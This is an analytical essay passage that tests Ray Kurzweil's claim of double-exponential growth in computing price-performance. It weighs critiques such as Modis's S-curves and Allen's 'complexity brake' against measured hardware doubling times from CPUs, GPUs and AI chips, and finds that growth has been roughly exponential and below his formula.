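Here M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint and α is the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis considered the difference noticeable once it reaches 15 percent, which happens when the curve is at about 13 percent of its ceiling and has a sevenfold rise left. He linked this point to the "knee" of a growth curve, the time when growth begins to have a serious effect on society. In his examples, which included US oil production and world population, the ceiling was at most 14 times the level at the knee.

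Modis is right that a long run of exponential growth does not rule out a ceiling. But his method for locating the ceiling works poorly for computers. Someone who applied it in 1970, judging that computers were already seriously affecting society, would have expected at most a fourteenfold improvement. Kurzweil's formula and Nordhaus's series both imply that price-performance rose nearly two-millionfold between 1970 and 2000. The estimate depends on a subjective choice of date because, as Modis pointed out, an exponential has no real knee.

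In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that he had made the same point about S-curves in his book. He objected that GDP, car accidents and AIDS cases, which Modis also discussed, are not information technologies, and that transistor counts belong to a single paradigm. He said that the measure that mattered was calculations per second per constant dollar, and that it was still speeding up. He dismissed the idea of a larger S-curve as irrelevant.

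That dismissal was too quick, because Kurzweil accepted in the same reply that physics sets an ultimate limit. He put the remaining room for improvement at "trillions fold". By his own formula, price-performance would improve a trillionfold between 2012 and about 2046, and a thousand-trillionfold by about 2052. Yet in 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century. Accelerating growth would reach any fixed limit sooner, so the limit matters more if his claim is right.

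### Whether the "law" is a law

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil's reasoning in MIT Technology Review in 2011. Most of their case, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines, is about how hard it is to write human-level software and understand the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their idea of a "complexity brake", another form of diminishing returns, by which brain research gets harder as scientists learn more. They also objected more generally that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. It describes past rates of progress, and such a pattern can stop at any time.

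In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He answered the general objection with a comparison to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the behaviour of the gas as a whole is highly predictable. He argued that individual inventions are likewise unpredictable, while the overall trend is regular.

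The comparison with a gas shows that unpredictable parts can add up to a predictable whole, but not that they do so in computing. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from assumptions about its molecules and test the result on many gases. Computing has only one history to test against, and Kurzweil's assumptions about spending and knowledge do not reproduce his own fitted curve.

Kurzweil also identified his five paradigms in hindsight, and all of them are successes, so they cannot show how often a successor arrives in time. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*, Nordhaus warns that laws like Moore's describe only technologies that survived, because the failures never enter the data. The same article reports that a wide range of products follow their own versions of Moore's law, so exponential improvement does not seem to require a technology that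 helps design its own successor, as computers do.

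## How price-performance has grown since the claim was made

Kurzweil's formula predicts price-performance for every future year, so later hardware can test it. His best-known forecast, in the 2001 essay, is that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023. He estimated that power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the same date but estimates the brain at 10^16 calculations per second. Halving the estimate barely changes the date, because by then the formula has price-performance doubling in less than a year. The test is how much computing $1,000 buys, so it doesn't depend on whether the brain estimates are right.

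### The forecast for 2023

The formula gives about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023 and 5 × 10^16 for 2025. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the chips' combined performance by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimate covers 24 types of chip, and the most widely sold ones affect it most.

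Epoch AI measured performance in bit-operations per second, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, because chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. A dollar spent in late 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by eight gives 1.75 × 10^11 operations per second on eight-bit numbers, or 1.75 × 10^14 per $1,000. The formula's value for 2025 is nearly 300 times higher. By early 2023, $1,000 was supposed to buy the computing power of a human brain, but it bought about 7 × 10^13 operations per second, 1/140 of even the lower target.

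Hardware in late 2025 had reached the level that the 2001 formula predicted for about 2017, so it was eight years behind. The delay will grow if hardware keeps improving more slowly than the formula predicts. Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 1.7 years. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2035. The essay also forecast that around 2049, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^26 calculations per second, enough to match all human brains together. At the same pace, that would not happen until the 2090s.

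The main text of Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted slower growth than its appendix. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the main text predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the appendix's formula reaches that level by about 2026. Even the slower forecast would require price-performance to double about every eight months from late 2025 until 2032.

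### How the choice of hardware changes the result

Epoch AI's figure is an average over all purchases, and better value was available. Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for AI, delivered 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. That number is based on what Google paid to have the chip made, because Google did not sell it directly. An outside buyer would probably have paid more.

Consumer graphics cards can also be better value than data-centre chips. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, defended Kurzweil's curve using the $270 AMD RX 7600 as an example. A commenter pointed out that NVIDIA's $1,600 RTX 4090 can do 661 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which is far more per dollar.

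| Hardware | Year | Type of number | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip sold | 2025 | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^14 | 290-fold |
| Google TPU v6e | 2025 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 110-fold |
| AMD RX 7600 | 2023 | 32-bit | 7.9 × 10^13 | 140-fold |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 2023 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26-fold |

Different assumptions would raise or lower these numbers. Counting four-bit operations would roughly double the performance figure for the average AI chip, while counting 16-bit ones would halve it. If Kurzweil's $1,000 is in dollars of about 2000, it was worth almost $1,900 in 2025, which would cut the 290-fold shortfall to about 150-fold. On the other hand, Kurzweil listed whole computers, whereas these prices cover only a chip or card and not the computer it needs. The performance figures are also theoretical peaks from specification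 sheets, and real programs usually run slower.

The hardest adjustment to judge is Kurzweil's switch to neural-network calculations from 2000 onward. He treated one ordinary calculation as equal to 100 neural-network ones, a gain he equated to about six years of progress. If the RX 7600's calculations were counted that way, the card would come close to the forecast for 2023. But the gain has been much smaller on actual hardware. The RTX 4090 does about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, and only eight times as many of the eight-bit operations that suit neural networks. The table's eight-bit figures already include that gain.

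The RTX 4090 comes closest to the forecast. Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would reduce its shortfall to a factor of about 15, not counting the cost of the rest of the computer. So the size of the shortfall is quite uncertain, but the forecast was too high on all of these measures.

### Doubling times since 2000

Growth rates are a better test of the claimed acceleration than levels. For example, if chip prices always leave out half the cost of a computer, the level is wrong by a factor of two but the doubling time is unaffected. The table compares measured doubling times with the formula's averages for the same years.

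| Hardware | Period | Measured doubling time | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors (CPUs) | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| CPUs | 2015–2022 | about 21 years | 1.0 years |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | 1.0 years |
| GPUs, one trend for the whole period | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |
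| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years | 1.0 years |
| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

The first five rows come from Coyle and Hampton (2023), *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, who extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched the benchmark scores of CPUs to their prices and allowed the trend to change in 2005 and 2015. They give their rates in base-10 logarithms, so their decline of 19.5 percent a year for 2000 to 2005 means that prices fell by 0.195 powers of ten a year, or 36 percent. The table converts these rates into doubling times.

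The 21-year doubling time for CPUs depends heavily on one benchmark. It is an average across four, and on one of them the cost of computing rose after 2015. Without that benchmark, the doubling time is nearly eight years. The slowdown is much better established, since price-performance growth slowed significantly on three of the four benchmarks after 2005 and again after 2015.

Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors use proportionally less power, had ended around 2004. It had let manufacturers pack more transistors onto a chip and run them faster without overheating it, and clock speeds stalled soon after it ended. In 2005, Kurzweil attributed about a third of the yearly gain in price-performance to faster transistors, so his explanation for the annual doubling was out of date almost as soon as he published it.

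GPUs improved faster than CPUs because they do many calculations in parallel, but their progress also slowed after 2015. Coyle and Hampton took their GPU data from a 2022 Epoch AI analysis of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, so the two results are not independent. The Epoch AI analysis found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years overall, and every 2.95 years for the cards that offered the best value in each month, which are the closest match to a record-setting series.

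Epoch AI's estimates of 2.46 years and 1.7 years measure different things, so the drop between them isn't evidence of acceleration. The earlier estimate gave every GPU model equal weight, including gaming cards, and used 32-bit performance. The later one weights AI chips by spending and includes the performance of their special circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied one class of hardware over a longer period. They collected data on 102 GPUs but left about a third out of their performance-per-dollar calculations because they could not find launch prices. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year for 16-bit numbers and 31.3 percent for 32-bit numbers. Adjusting prices for inflation would add three or four percentage points to these rates. The chips' 16-bit speed rose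 by 62 percent a year, but performance per dollar grew more slowly because launch prices rose by 15 percent a year.

Some of this growth came from a change that manufacturers can't keep repeating. GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the older chips. Adding 16-bit circuits, and then Tensor Cores, which specialise in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9 percent a year, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor, by 8 percent. Calculations per second therefore overstate progress for programs that spend much of their time waiting for data.

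NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted a rate that would match Kurzweil's. According to "Huang's law," AI performance rose a thousandfold from 2016 to 2024, doubling every 0.8 years. But Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this figure comes from comparing 16-bit operations on the older chip with four-bit operations on the newer one. The figure also doesn't account for price.

The most recent growth was uneven. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, which corresponds to doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was just 6 percent a year until mid-2024. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. That was close to the formula's rate of 118 percent a year, but it followed a long period of slow growth and came from a single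 generation of chips.

A longer comparison gives almost the same result as the three-year trend. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016. That is a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years. The formula implies an improvement of about 770 times over the same period.

### Whether short periods are misleading

Defenders of Kurzweil's curve argue that these studies cover too little time or too few kinds of hardware. According to the LessWrong post, each of Kurzweil's paradigms follows an S-curve, so a study of GPUs alone will measure the rise and decline of GPUs instead of the long-run trend. On this view, the next paradigm could restore the lost growth.

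In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), Steve Jurvetson presented Kurzweil's chart as a double exponential and wrote that price-performance had been doubling every year for thirty years. He has kept updating the chart, which now follows the best hardware from CPUs to GPUs and then to specialised AI chips. Someone who tracked only Intel's processors would miss most of the progress of the past 15 years.

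But the chart's gain of about 10^21 over 128 years doesn't show that growth is accelerating, because a constant doubling time of 1.8 years would produce the same gain. By 2023, Jurvetson himself was describing the trend as a "pure exponential."

The LessWrong post went further, claiming that Kurzweil's trend had continued essentially unabated through 2023. Its own example contradicts this, since the RX 7600's price-performance is about 1/140 of what Kurzweil's formula gives. The error is easy to make on a logarithmic chart, where a hundredfold gap looks small, and the post's curve was also fitted by eye.

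A commenter who had worked as a chip designer used a list of the cheapest computing available at each date to measure how long a hundredfold improvement took. It took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012, so the average doubling time rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. This trend is the opposite of the one Kurzweil described. The result depends on which machines the list's compilers included, but the comparison covers 26 years.

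The post also forecast that computing would become roughly ten times cheaper by 2030 if growth were exponential, and closer to a thousand times cheaper if it were superexponential. By late 2025, almost three years later, growth at a constant rate would have produced a 2.5-fold improvement on the way to a tenfold gain, or about a fifteenfold improvement on the way to a thousandfold gain. Accelerating growth would start more slowly, but Kurzweil's formula still implies more than an eightfold improvement by then. The actual improvement in Epoch AI's series was 2.5-fold, which so far matches the exponential forecast.

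A new paradigm could still bring a sudden jump, but to return to the formula by 2030, the average AI chip would have to improve about 16,000-fold in five years, doubling about every four months. The argument about short periods also needs a limit, because without one its supporters could explain any shortfall as a pause before the next paradigm. The record since 2000 already includes the shift from CPUs to GPUs and specialised AI chips, and that shift did not bring price-performance back to the curve.

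### What Kurzweil says now

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil presents a new chart of the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023 and calls the result a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. Such a line represents ordinary exponential growth, and he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. The chart leaves out the mechanical machines of the early twentieth century, but Kurzweil writes that approximate figures for electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s.

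He was more definite in interviews. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", whereas the original claim was that the line curves. He said that the gain had been the same every year, in exponential terms, for 81 years. At South by Southwest, an audience member asked whether the Kurzweil curve was still accurate. In Coconote's transcript, *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*, he says yes, gives a doubling time of 1.4 years, and explains that the line would curve if growth were not quite exponential but that it "is actually a straight line".

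Kurzweil also wrote in the 2024 book that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that progress towards the Singularity was on schedule. His formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is twenty times larger. He told Science Friday that the latest hardware did 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, which is one-eightieth of the formula's value for 2023. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, he put a newer NVIDIA chip at half a trillion on the same measure, which the formula gave for about 2019. Kurzweil's own data therefore show about the same shortfall as Epoch AI's.

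In several of these talks, including one in Barcelona transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said that computing per dollar had improved 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939. This figure fits the half-trillion chip, whereas 135 billion would give about 19 quadrillion. A 75-quadrillion-fold gain is 56 doublings, or one every 1.5 years. The formula's average for 1939 to 2023 is also about 1.5 years, because slow early growth offsets faster later growth. The total therefore fits either steady exponential growth or a double exponential, and only the pace within the period can distinguish them.

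Kurzweil still sometimes cites faster rates. He told Science Friday that computing in the cloud becomes twice as fast every year for the same money, and in Barcelona he said that information technology's prices fall by 50 percent a year. Both statements imply annual doubling, which is faster than his sixteen-month doubling time but is still a constant rate. MIT News (2025) quoted him as saying that "the rate of progress is accelerating", but he was speaking about technology in general.

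In the book's introduction and these talks, Kurzweil neither repeats nor withdraws the claim of double-exponential growth in price-performance. He describes growth close to the essentially straight line he saw in 1995.
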